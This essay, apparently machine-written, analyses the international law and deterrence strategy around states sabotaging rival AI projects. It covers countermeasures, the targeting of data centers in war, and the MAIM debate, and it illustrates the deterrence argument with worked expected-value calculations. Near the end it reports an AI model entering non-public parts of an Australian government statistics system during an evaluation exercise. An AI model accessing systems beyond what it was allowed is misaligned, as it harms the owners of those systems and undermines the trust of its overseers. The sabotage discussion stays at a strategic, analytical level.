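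Article 51 starts from the loss, so it would be difficult to stretch it to cover a reply designed to restore the ratio of computing power. In the earlier example, that meant destroying about 33 units in reply to a loss of 20. The United States, Ireland, Japan and Denmark have supported a looser test, under which a state may go beyond its own injury if that is needed to secure compliance. The commission rejected that test, and Dias agrees, because it would let a state justify ever harsher measures against a stubborn opponent.

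The last condition favors switching machines off over destroying their contents. B could block the site's network connections and restore them when A pays. Deleting weights that have no backup would be permanent, and the commission warns that irreparable damage can amount to punishment. The rule isn't absolute, because any shutdown causes some lost time that can't be recovered. But if two measures would work equally well and B can reverse only one of them, B has to choose that one.

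### If A has already stopped

A may have finished the sabotage and left by the time B's engineers find the code. B can then no longer justify countermeasures as a way to stop the sabotage, only as a way to seek reparation. The commission deliberately allowed countermeasures to seek reparation, because otherwise a state could escape all pressure by ending its wrongdoing quickly.

B would have to ask for compensation and give A a chance to respond before acting against the data center. A would probably deny everything. If it did, B could go ahead, but would have to stop as soon as A paid. If an international court with power to bind both states were already hearing the dispute and A was cooperating with it, B could not start a countermeasure and would have to suspend any it had begun. Few disputes between great powers reach such a court, because it usually needs both states' consent to hear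 a case.

B may not strike to prevent an attack that has yet to happen. But Dias and the Tallinn experts both accept that closely connected attacks by the same state can form one continuing breach, so B need not wait for each new attack before responding. If A spoiled a training run every few months to keep B behind, B could argue that the breach had never stopped.

### Sites in other countries, and help from allies

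Suppose A's company trains its model in a third country, C. A's breach excuses B only in relation to A. If B hacks into a data center in C, it may violate C's sovereignty, and it has no defense against C's complaint. This is true no matter who owns the site, so it applies both to American companies' data centers in the Gulf and to the computing that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia.

A third state that hosts a company from the attacking state could consent to the victim state's retaliation on its territory. The victim might also have a separate claim against the host state if the host had knowingly let the attacker launch the sabotage from its territory. Merely hosting the company doesn't breach international law.

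B's allies may want to act on its behalf, especially if B has weak hackers or fears A. Estonia's president backed that idea in May 2019, and four months later France declared that international law did not allow it. Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ireland and Poland have since joined Estonia in supporting some version of it. States have sometimes acted for others outside cyberspace. For example, European countries, Australia, New Zealand and Canada imposed trade sanctions on Argentina after it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. The commission found such practice too limited to support a rule and left the matter open in Article 54.

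Dias sees growing support for countermeasures by states that share a legal interest in the obligation that was breached, such as the ban on genocide or aggression. A secret attack on one company's model is unlikely to breach such an obligation. An ally can still help B carry out B's countermeasure, for example by tracing the intruders, as long as the help breaks no other rule. If the ally itself shuts down A's data center, it needs its own legal justification.

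### If A only spied

If A copied B's model weights and changed nothing, B probably has no right to take countermeasures. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, although its methods can be unlawful. The African Union would object to the break-in itself, and France might too. Most governments would see too little effect on B's territory to justify countermeasures, however valuable the weights were.

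B can still expel A's diplomats, tighten export controls or bring criminal charges, even if A has not broken international law. It can also spy on A. But if B disabled A's data center, B might be the first of the two to act unlawfully.

The same applies to an intruder who has gained access but done nothing with it. B's government may fear that the intruder's code is there for sabotage, and it can remove the code from its own networks at once. But it can't treat a possible future breach of international law as one that has already happened.

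### When sabotage justifies force

B may not blow up the data center as a countermeasure, even if the explosion would harm A less than a long shutdown. A cyber operation that wrecks the machinery may fall under the same ban on force, since NATO members judge whether an operation is force by its consequences, not the weapon used. Their usual examples are wrecked infrastructure and aircraft brought down by hacking. Many would also consider severe economic harm, though they have not said how much would count as force.

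Schmitt and the other Tallinn experts suggested several factors for doubtful cases, including how severe, direct and immediate the damage is and whether the operation has a military character. Corrupted gradients would score low on most of them, and Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force. Stuxnet is the closest real example of sabotage that may have been one. Many lawyers believe it was, because it broke centrifuges, but no state, including Iran, has publicly said so. Malware that burned out thousands of chips would be more like Stuxnet than like a spoiled calculation.

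Even a use of force doesn't always give the victim a right to use force in return. The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that only the gravest forms of force are armed attacks, judged by their scale and effects. Most governments accept that distinction. If A burned out another state's cluster, that state might therefore be the victim of unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States rejects the distinction and claims a right of self-defense against any unlawful use of force. A few of the Tallinn experts would allow limited force in reply to force below the level of an armed attack.

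The same experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet had been an armed attack. A cyberattack that killed many people, for instance by cutting the power to hospitals along with a data center, would much more clearly be one. B could then use force, but only as much as it needed to end the attack or prevent further imminent attacks. If A had already withdrawn and B's engineers had cleaned the network, a missile fired at A's best cluster three months later would look like a reprisal, which the UN Charter forbids. If the two states were already at war, the law of armed conflict would determine whether B could attack the site.

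## When may a commercial data center be attacked in war?

In war, a state may attack a commercial data center only if the site contributes to the enemy's military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, it must not attack if it expects excessive harm to civilians. It isn't enough that the owner sells computing to the enemy's army, or that the enemy bombed a data center first. Nobody has published evidence that Amazon's sites in the Gulf or the computing center at Sharif University met this test.

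### The same rules for both sides

The law of armed conflict applies as soon as states start fighting each other, whatever they call the fighting, and it binds both sides equally. Just Security's *A Targeting Primer on the Iran War* argues that the United States and Israel broke the UN Charter by attacking Iran, but that this did not expand the range of targets Iran could lawfully attack. If A's sabotage of B's cluster led to open war, B would have no broader right than A to bomb the other's data centers.

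Most of the targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined it, while the United States, Israel and Iran have not. The core rules still bind those three as customary law.

### The two-part test

An object is a military objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian, and neither side may attack them. A commercial data center is not military by nature, and its location seldom matters unless it stands on a military base. An attacker therefore has to consider how the armed forces are using it now (its use) and how they are going to use it (its purpose).

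Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that a data center contributes to military action if, for example, it processes military intelligence, helps plan operations or runs AI for the armed forces. They say it doesn't if it only stores personnel files on civilian park rangers, even though the rangers work for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

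The advantage gained from an attack has to be military. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, also by Schmitt, excludes political, economic and psychological gains, including general pressure on the enemy to give up. If Iran hit Amazon's data centers to scare investors away from the Gulf, that aim could not make them lawful targets.

Lawyers disagree about how the law applies when the armed forces keep copies of their data elsewhere. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at West Point, suggests that destroying one copy might then bring too little military advantage to justify an attack. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says the attacker should ignore backups when assessing the advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt think the advantage is smaller but remains, so it justifies less harm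 to civilians.

Past military use doesn't by itself make a data center a lawful target. Anthropic built Claude partly on chips at Amazon's Indiana campus, and the US military reportedly used Claude in its strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar at Harvard, told The Intercept that the campus could be a lawful target if it were currently training the model for military operations, for example to classify objects better.

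The United States reads the test broadly enough to include objects that sustain the enemy's war effort economically, such as oil for export. Most states and scholars reject this reading because almost any business could then be a target. An enemy of the United States could use the same argument to justify attacking AI companies with large revenues.

### Why a contract is not enough

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon contract for cloud computing in military operations. Klonowska and Schmitt say that such a contract doesn't make a company's data centers military objectives, because a particular site must itself serve the armed forces to qualify. Microsoft reserves two groups of data centers, in Iowa and Virginia, for the Pentagon. Kalpouzos considers centers that support this contract lawful targets, but that view doesn't cover a Microsoft site that hosts school email.

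Ukraine's attacks on warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, in July 2026 raised the same issue. President Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied parts for military drones, which, if true, could make them lawful targets. But the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* points out that a common shareholder doesn't make the company's other warehouses lawful targets. By the same reasoning, the list of 18 American companies that Iran's Revolutionary Guard called "legitimate targets" had no legal effect, because it named companies rather than sites with a known military function.

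The West Point professors give contracts more weight, arguing that a contract for the military use of a center's equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends to do with it. This is reasonable if the contract covers identified machines that the army is about to start using. But they go too far when they suggest that very powerful private computers might qualify because an army could turn to them for battlefield simulations. Every frontier training cluster would then be at risk from the first day of a war. Schmitt's standard is stricter and more convincing. It requires the attacker to have reliable evidence that the enemy will use the site, and the possibility of converting it isn't enough.

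### When the attacker isn't sure

If the attacker doubts that a data center is a military objective, the prevailing rule is to treat it as civilian. Under the US Defense Department's manual, commanders should presume that it is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. They don't need to be certain that it is a military objective, and how much doubt they can accept depends on the value of the target and on how many civilians they would harm if they were wrong.

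This rule is hard to apply to cloud computing. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) explains that providers move work between sites as demand changes and hide what runs where, for security and commercial reasons. An attacker may know that the enemy's army uses Amazon but not which building it uses on a given day. The rule therefore protects some sites that serve the military, but without it an attacker could bomb every site the company owns.

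### A building that hosts military AI and banks

Suppose a building in state B holds 1,000 racks of servers. A hundred racks run an AI model that helps B's air force choose targets, and the other 900 belong to banks and a hospital. State A wants to hit the building with a missile, which can't hit only the military racks.

On the prevailing view, the whole building is a military objective, even if only a small share of it is used for military purposes. But A must still obey the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts damage to the civilian parts of the target itself as civilian harm, but the United States and Israel don't.

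| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries among staff in the building | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to a civilian building next door | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who foreseeably die because hospital systems fail | Counts | Counts |
| Destruction of the 900 civilian racks | Doesn't count | Counts, if A can identify them as civilian |
| Loss of the banks' data | Doesn't count | Disputed, because lawyers disagree on whether data is an object |
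| Customers who can't see their accounts for a few days | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

If the air force can't run its model anywhere else, A gains a lot by destroying the building, and the attack would probably be lawful on either view as long as A expected few deaths. If the air force can switch to another center within minutes, A gains little, and the loss of 900 civilian racks could well be excessive on the Red Cross view. On the American and Israeli view, the attack might still be lawful. The Red Cross view would also require A to hack the military servers instead, if that was feasible and would work as well.

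The two views differ less for a typical cloud data center than in this example, because military and civilian customers may share the same machines, which would leave few racks that A could identify as purely civilian. On a campus with several buildings, A must judge each building separately, and a military tenant in one doesn't make the others targets.

If a hospital uses the data center, harm to its patients could matter more than damage to the servers. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that outages after Ukraine's strikes on Yandex affected glucose monitors, which some people with diabetes rely on. An attacker must weigh such injuries if it can foresee them, but it seldom has a list of the data center's customers.

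Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, take a stricter position than either of these views, arguing that bombing a data center with both military and civilian servers risks being indiscriminate because no bomb can hit only the military ones. This argument is weak if the whole building is a single military objective, since a missile aimed at the building is then aimed at a lawful target, but it is stronger if the civilian servers keep their protection.

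### The Amazon sites

Iranian media said the March strikes were meant to identify the data centers' military role. This explanation damages Iran's legal case, because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking it and so can't bomb a building to find out what is inside. Hickey and colleagues report that Iran also claimed the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. That is a better justification, because the sites could have been military objectives if Iran had good evidence that this was still happening.

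Iran has published no such evidence. It is also not publicly known whether any of its enemies' armed forces used these buildings on March 1, what Iran knew beforehand, or how much civilian harm it expected. American rules on where contractors may keep military data make it unlikely that such data was stored there. Klonowska and Schmitt think running AI is a more plausible military use, because armies want computing close to the fighting to avoid delays. They conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or planned military use, but that the public facts don't allow a definite verdict. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes.

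The July strike on the data center in Bahrain is harder to justify because the center was already out of service. Iran would need evidence that an enemy force was about to use it again.

Even less is publicly known about the Tehran data centers that American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed on March 5. SMEX, a digital rights group, says one was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. If the Guard was using it for operations, it was probably a lawful target.

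### The Sharif computing center

The case for attacking Sharif rests on the university's connections. The United States, the European Union and Britain had sanctioned it for allegedly cooperating with Iran's military and nuclear programs, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that Israel had announced it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, and that the data center supported Iran's AI platform. Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) mentions reports that the target may have been computing for defense research. A university spokesman called Sharif "a purely academic institution" and said all the students had already left, according to Arab Times (2026).

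Sanctions on a university, like a company's military contract, don't show what a particular building was doing. Evidence is missing about what the servers were running on April 6, what the attackers knew about it, and what military advantage they expected. A national AI platform isn't military merely because the government supports it. If the center was running missile simulations for the Guard, it was probably a military objective, and the empty campus would have reduced the expected deaths. The lost research archive would count against the attack only on the Red Cross view, and only if data is an object.

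### Why "they hit ours" is no defense

After the strikes on Yandex in October, Zelensky said that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). An attack on a lawful target is still lawful if the motive is revenge. But the enemy's earlier attack on a similar site doesn't excuse attacking a civilian target. Ukraine would have to show that each Yandex center served Russia's armed forces, whatever Russia had done to data centers in Kyiv.

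The only possible exception is a belligerent reprisal, an act that would normally violate the law of armed conflict but that a state commits to make its enemy stop violating that law. Punishment and revenge are not lawful aims. Reprisals are similar to peacetime countermeasures, but the conditions are even stricter. The enemy's violation must be continuing, and the victim must first demand that it stop, give a warning and exhaust other means. A very senior official must approve the reprisal, and the state must announce it as one, keep it proportionate and end it once the enemy complies.

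Additional Protocol I bans all reprisals against civilian objects in wars between its parties, including Russia and Ukraine. The treaty ban would not apply in a war between China and the United States, because the United States hasn't joined the Protocol. If either bombed a civilian data center and called it a reprisal, the legality of the attack would depend on customary law. The United States disputes that customary law contains the same ban.

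Only the victim may take a reprisal, and only against the state responsible. Iran therefore couldn't justify hitting a civilian site in Bahrain by pointing to American violations. In July 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy an Iranian bridge or power plant every time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Schmitt thinks such strikes would be unlawful unless each bridge or plant was a military objective, partly because the United States was not the victim of the attacks on ships.

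### The staff

People who work for an AI company or a cloud provider are civilians, and they lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Red Cross's guidance, which Hickey and colleagues summarize, sets three conditions for direct participation. The person's act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or to hurt protected people or property, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to support one side by harming the other.

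An engineer who trained a general model that an army later bought would almost certainly not meet the test of direct causation. Someone who adjusts a targeting model during an operation to help pilots find particular launchers is much closer to meeting it. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy might claim that anyone refining AI for targeting, or writing software for military hacking, is taking part in hostilities. The law is unsettled, but general work on weapons production doesn't count as taking part, so killing AI researchers at home because their work might help an army in future would be unlawful.

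A technician who repairs cooling units stays a civilian even if the data center is a lawful target. The attacker must count the technician's expected death or injury when it assesses proportionality. In March the Guard warned employees to leave American companies' sites, but the warning did not remove the protection of any who stayed.

### Separating and marking civilian computing

States must take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from attack, which may include keeping military computing out of shared buildings. North Korean hackers attacked South Korea's dedicated military data center in 2017 without affecting civilian services. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained data centers that the military can place away from civilian ones. Where an army has to share a building, Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that it avoid buildings that host health or banking data.

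Moffet and Travers want states to separate military and civilian data centers physically, as they would keep a munitions factory out of a residential area. The main objection is that armies rent commercial computing because it is often better than what they could build. Buzatu proposes strict compartments within shared systems where full separation isn't possible, and talks between states, companies and civil society on common standards.

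The Red Cross is also developing a digital emblem, a secure marker that software can read, to identify the computers of hospitals and some humanitarian organizations. A prototype was deployed in July 2026. The emblem could warn off hackers who want to obey the law, but a drone wouldn't detect it, and it isn't meant for ordinary commercial data centers.

Separating military from civilian computing would help an AI developer only if the separation applied to training as well as to running the finished model. A company could run its military model in a building reserved for the army and still make its main cluster a target by updating the model on that cluster during the war.

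## Would the threat of retaliation in kind prevent the first strike?

The threat of retaliation in kind could probably stop a state from sabotaging a rival's AI project for a modest gain. It would do much less to stop a state that expects to stay hidden, has little AI of its own to lose, or believes that its rival is about to become dominant. These states also have the most reason to attack.

### Two threats that undermine each other

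Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), state A threatens to sabotage state B's AI project to deter B from bidding for dominance. B threatens retaliation to deter that sabotage. If B's threat is convincing, it makes A's threat unconvincing, because B can keep building, believing that A won't dare to attack.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest weakness in the credibility of MAIM. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. For instance, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive for a devastating reply. They think each feature is either absent or doubtful in the sabotage of AI projects. They also note that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack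 with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in AI Frontiers in September 2025 that this argument holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They describe MAIM as preemption, like American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, and say that it "doesn't depend on retaliation." A acts when B's project looks like an imminent threat, whether or not B has attacked anyone. They also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because B may hold back for fear of losing its project even if it could never prove who ruined it.

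This answers only half of the objection, because it explains why A doesn't need to be able to retaliate but not why A wouldn't fear B's retaliation. Their own example of the US power grid even supports their critics, because if American nuclear threats have helped protect the grid, similar threats might protect a training cluster from open attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about norms is a better answer. They expect governments to start treating a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defense, so other countries would have less sympathy for a sabotaged state that retaliated. But Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently see training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable.

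Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that B may ignore the threat of sabotage because halting its project would be about as bad as losing it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage and reply that the threat would still slow B down by forcing it to spend resources on protection, and would steer it toward less alarming methods.

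The same difficulty affects B's threat of retaliation. If A expects B to sabotage its project sooner or later anyway, A has little to gain by holding back. B therefore has to convince A both that it will retaliate if attacked and that it will not sabotage A's project otherwise.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose A is deciding once, and only once, whether to sabotage B's training run. A will attack if what it expects to gain is greater than what it expects to lose:

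chance of success × gain > chance of attribution × chance of reply × loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A's sabotage has a 0.6 chance of success and A values the delay to state B at 100 units, so its expected gain is 60. There is a 0.7 chance that B identifies A as the attacker. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that it retaliates in kind, and A would then lose 150 units. A's expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 × 150, or 52.5, so A attacks. If the chance that B retaliates after identifying A rises to 0.7, the expected loss is 73.5 and A does not attack. A's expected gain and loss are equal when that chance is about 0.57.

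| What changes | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, with a reply chance of 0.5 | 60 | 52.5 | Yes |
| Reply chance of 0.7 | 60 | 73.5 | No |
| Reply chance of 0.7, but an attribution chance of only 0.3 | 60 | 31.5 | Yes |
| Reply chance of 0.7, but A has only 20 units to lose | 60 | 9.8 | Yes |
| Reply chance of 0.7, but a gain of 1,000 units | 600 | 73.5 | Yes |

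B can make its reply more likely, for example by promising one in public, and in the second row that is enough to deter A. In the last three rows, A's expected losses would be too small to deter it even if B were certain to reply whenever it identified A. They would be only 45, 14 and 105.

The calculation assumes that A's leaders weigh gains and losses calmly and that B's retaliation always succeeds. It also leaves out anything that happens afterward, including a second attack by A.

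### Will B know who did it?

An attribution chance of 0.7 is high for covert sabotage, because B first has to notice that something is wrong. If B has a 0.5 chance of noticing and then a 0.6 chance of identifying A, the chance of attribution is 0.3, as in the third row of the table. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution even harder, because it could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns.

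Repeated sabotage is riskier for A than a single attack. If each attack independently has a 0.3 chance of exposing A, three attacks have about a 0.66 chance of exposing it at least once. A would have to keep attacking to hold B back for long, so B's threat may do more to stop a campaign than to prevent the first attack.

### Can B still reply, and would it?

Sabotaging a training cluster doesn't destroy B's missiles or disband its hackers, so B is better off in that respect than a country that has lost its nuclear forces in a first strike. But its ability to retaliate covertly may not last. A nuclear power can tell its rivals that it has submarines at sea without revealing where they are, but if B proves that it has access to A's cluster, A's engineers will look for the flaw that allows it and close it. They can also search their networks and back up their current training run just before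 A attacks.

If B's retaliation has only a 0.8 chance of working, the expected loss in the second row of the table falls from 73.5 to 58.8, and A attacks after all.

If its hackers failed, B could use missiles, but firing them at another nuclear power would risk a far larger war. Mazarr recalls in his later essay that he and two RAND colleagues doubted that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They were criticizing MAIM, but the same limit applies to large-scale retaliation for a MAIM attack. To hurt A, though, B might only need to disable A's best cluster.

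States have answered only about half of known destructive cyber operations with cyber operations of their own, and most of those replies were mild. The chance of a reply that deprives A of its best cluster is therefore probably well below 0.5, unless governments treat attacks on AI projects very differently from past attacks.

B may also hesitate to retaliate after an attack, because retaliating won't recover its lost training run and could provoke another attack. B's best reason to retaliate is to make its next threat believable, but that matters less if its leaders think the race will be over within months.

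### When the gain is too large

A's decision could depend more on what it thinks B is about to achieve than on anything B threatens. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a single state with superintelligence could overwhelm the rest, as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. If A fears this from B, it would rather lose a cluster than let it happen. In the last row of the table, A would lose only 150 units even if B were certain to retaliate and succeed, against an expected gain of 600.

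A will seldom be sure that B is so close to dominance. Suppose preventing B's dominance is worth 1,000 units to A, but A sees only a one-in-ten chance that B is about to achieve it, and otherwise gains nothing by attacking. A's expected gain is then 60 again, and a 0.7 chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. If A's intelligence service raises its estimate to one in five, the expected gain doubles to 120 and A attacks. Attacking becomes worthwhile for A once its estimate passes about 12 percent, and nobody can estimate the progress of a secret AI project that precisely.

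Mazarr thinks this situation is unlikely to arise. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on the others. He also cites reports that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. But Hendrycks and Khoja worry that thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, the threat of retaliation in kind will be weakest when B most needs it.

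B could threaten something much worse than retaliation in kind. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and hides its progress. If A would lose 100,000 units, a chance of retaliation of just under one percent would outweigh even the expected gain of 600. So such a threat can deter A even if A thinks B is very unlikely to carry it out.

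Wildeford and Delaney call this "a risky strategy," though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It keeps open the chance of a decisive American victory, but the United States might misidentify its attacker or mistake an accident for sabotage, and then have to choose between starting a catastrophic war and abandoning its commitment. The threat is also hardly credible as a response to a spoiled training run.

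### The leader has the most to lose

The state that leads in AI has more to lose from an exchange of sabotage, because it has more data centers, more valuable companies and an economy that depends more on them. It also has less reason to attack, since it is already ahead. The threat of retaliation in kind is weaker against a state that is behind, because that state has more to gain from slowing its rival and less for the rival to hit.

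The threat of retaliation in kind doesn't work against states such as North Korea, Iran and Russia, which have no leading AI project to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. To deter such countries, the United States would have to threaten something else, such as sanctions or military force.

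The effect on China is harder to judge. China has less computing power to lose than the United States, but if both lost the same amount, China would be further behind. The threat of retaliation in kind should therefore deter Chinese leaders somewhat, unless they think they are about to lose the AI race anyway.

The United States also has a reason not to make the threat too freely. It benefits more than any other country from the norm against attacking data centers in peacetime, and a policy of retaliating in kind would weaken that norm.

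### Making the attack less useful

B can also change A's decision by making sabotage less likely to work. Frelinger and Mueller take this approach in their AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and in nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War rivalry, and recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller present it as a way to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes, not as a way to win the race or slow it down.

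Some measures would both lower A's expected gain and raise its expected loss. If B regularly repeats part of its training calculations on separate machines, it will find corrupted results sooner, lose less work and have fresher evidence of who was responsible. Suppose this lowers A's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises the chance of attribution from 0.3 to 0.5. With a 0.7 chance of reply, A's expected gain falls from 60 to 40 while its expected loss rises from 31.5 to 52.5, so A no longer attacks.

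Resilience also works against states with no AI to lose, and B doesn't have to identify the attacker to benefit from it. It can help B even if nobody attacks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on ordinary AI accidents, Jackson (2026) suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable, make the main argument against hiding and heavily protecting them. They warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. If B buries its best cluster under a mountain, A may conclude that quiet sabotage is no longer possible and consider missiles instead. Hendrycks and Khoja add that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take time and make it less competitive.

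Mazarr would accept more concealment. He proposes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, as well as hardening it and adding spare capacity. Backups and better checks seem the safer place to start, because they limit the damage from sabotage without hiding B's progress. But they wouldn't be enough against a truly desperate attacker. In the example where the gain is 1,000 units, B would have to cut A's chance of success to about 7 percent before the threat of retaliation could deter A.

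### Promising not to attack

Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint in what he calls a "Resilient Equilibrium." The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would use its new AI capabilities with restraint, to give China less reason to expect subjugation.

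Besides relying on promises, he would have the United States keep investing in AI, watch China's progress closely and preserve its ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools. He objects to threatening preventive attacks because he thinks such threats reverse the logic of the Cold War. In his account, peace lasted because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent.

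A promise not to sabotage AI projects would be hard to verify, because A could break it in secret. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. But a legally binding promise could still help B, since B would no longer have to argue about whether corrupting a training run is unlawful. A political promise wouldn't settle the legal question, though breaking it would embarrass A.

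Shared dangers may make restraint easier to agree on. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to model the AI race. When he adds cumulative risks such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals, he finds they could create conditions for cooperation to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, and it wouldn't stop either country from sabotaging the other's training runs.

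### The US-China incident channel

Before the September 2026 summit between the United States and China in Washington, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). After the summit, both governments announced a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November. China's foreign ministry also said that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

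A channel like this could reduce the chance that B blames A for something A didn't do. False blame weakens deterrence as well as causing unjustified attacks. Suppose A would face a 0.2 chance of being blamed even if it did nothing, because B might mistake an accident or another country's attack for A's work. With a reply chance of 0.7, A's expected loss from retaliation would be 21 units if it held back and 73.5 if it attacked. Attacking would add only 52.5 units to its expected loss, which is less than the expected gain of 60, so A would attack. Without the risk of false blame, attacking would add the full 73.5 units, and A would hold back.

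An incident in Australia shows how such a mistake could happen. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of the country's Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese government system during a crisis, officials in Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered it. A quick message from Washington could help if the company had noticed the intrusion and told the US government.

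The channel would be less useful if A had sabotaged B. A would deny it, as governments usually do, and B would have little reason to believe a denial. B could still use the channel to demand privately that A stop, or to tell A that a failure in A's cluster was retaliation.

The governments may not intend the channel for accusations. Bessent described it as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

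The first AI dialogue between China and the United States took place within their economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can agree on procedures, but in an emergency they may not know what their own intelligence services have done, so even a sincere denial from them would be weak evidence that their country was not responsible.
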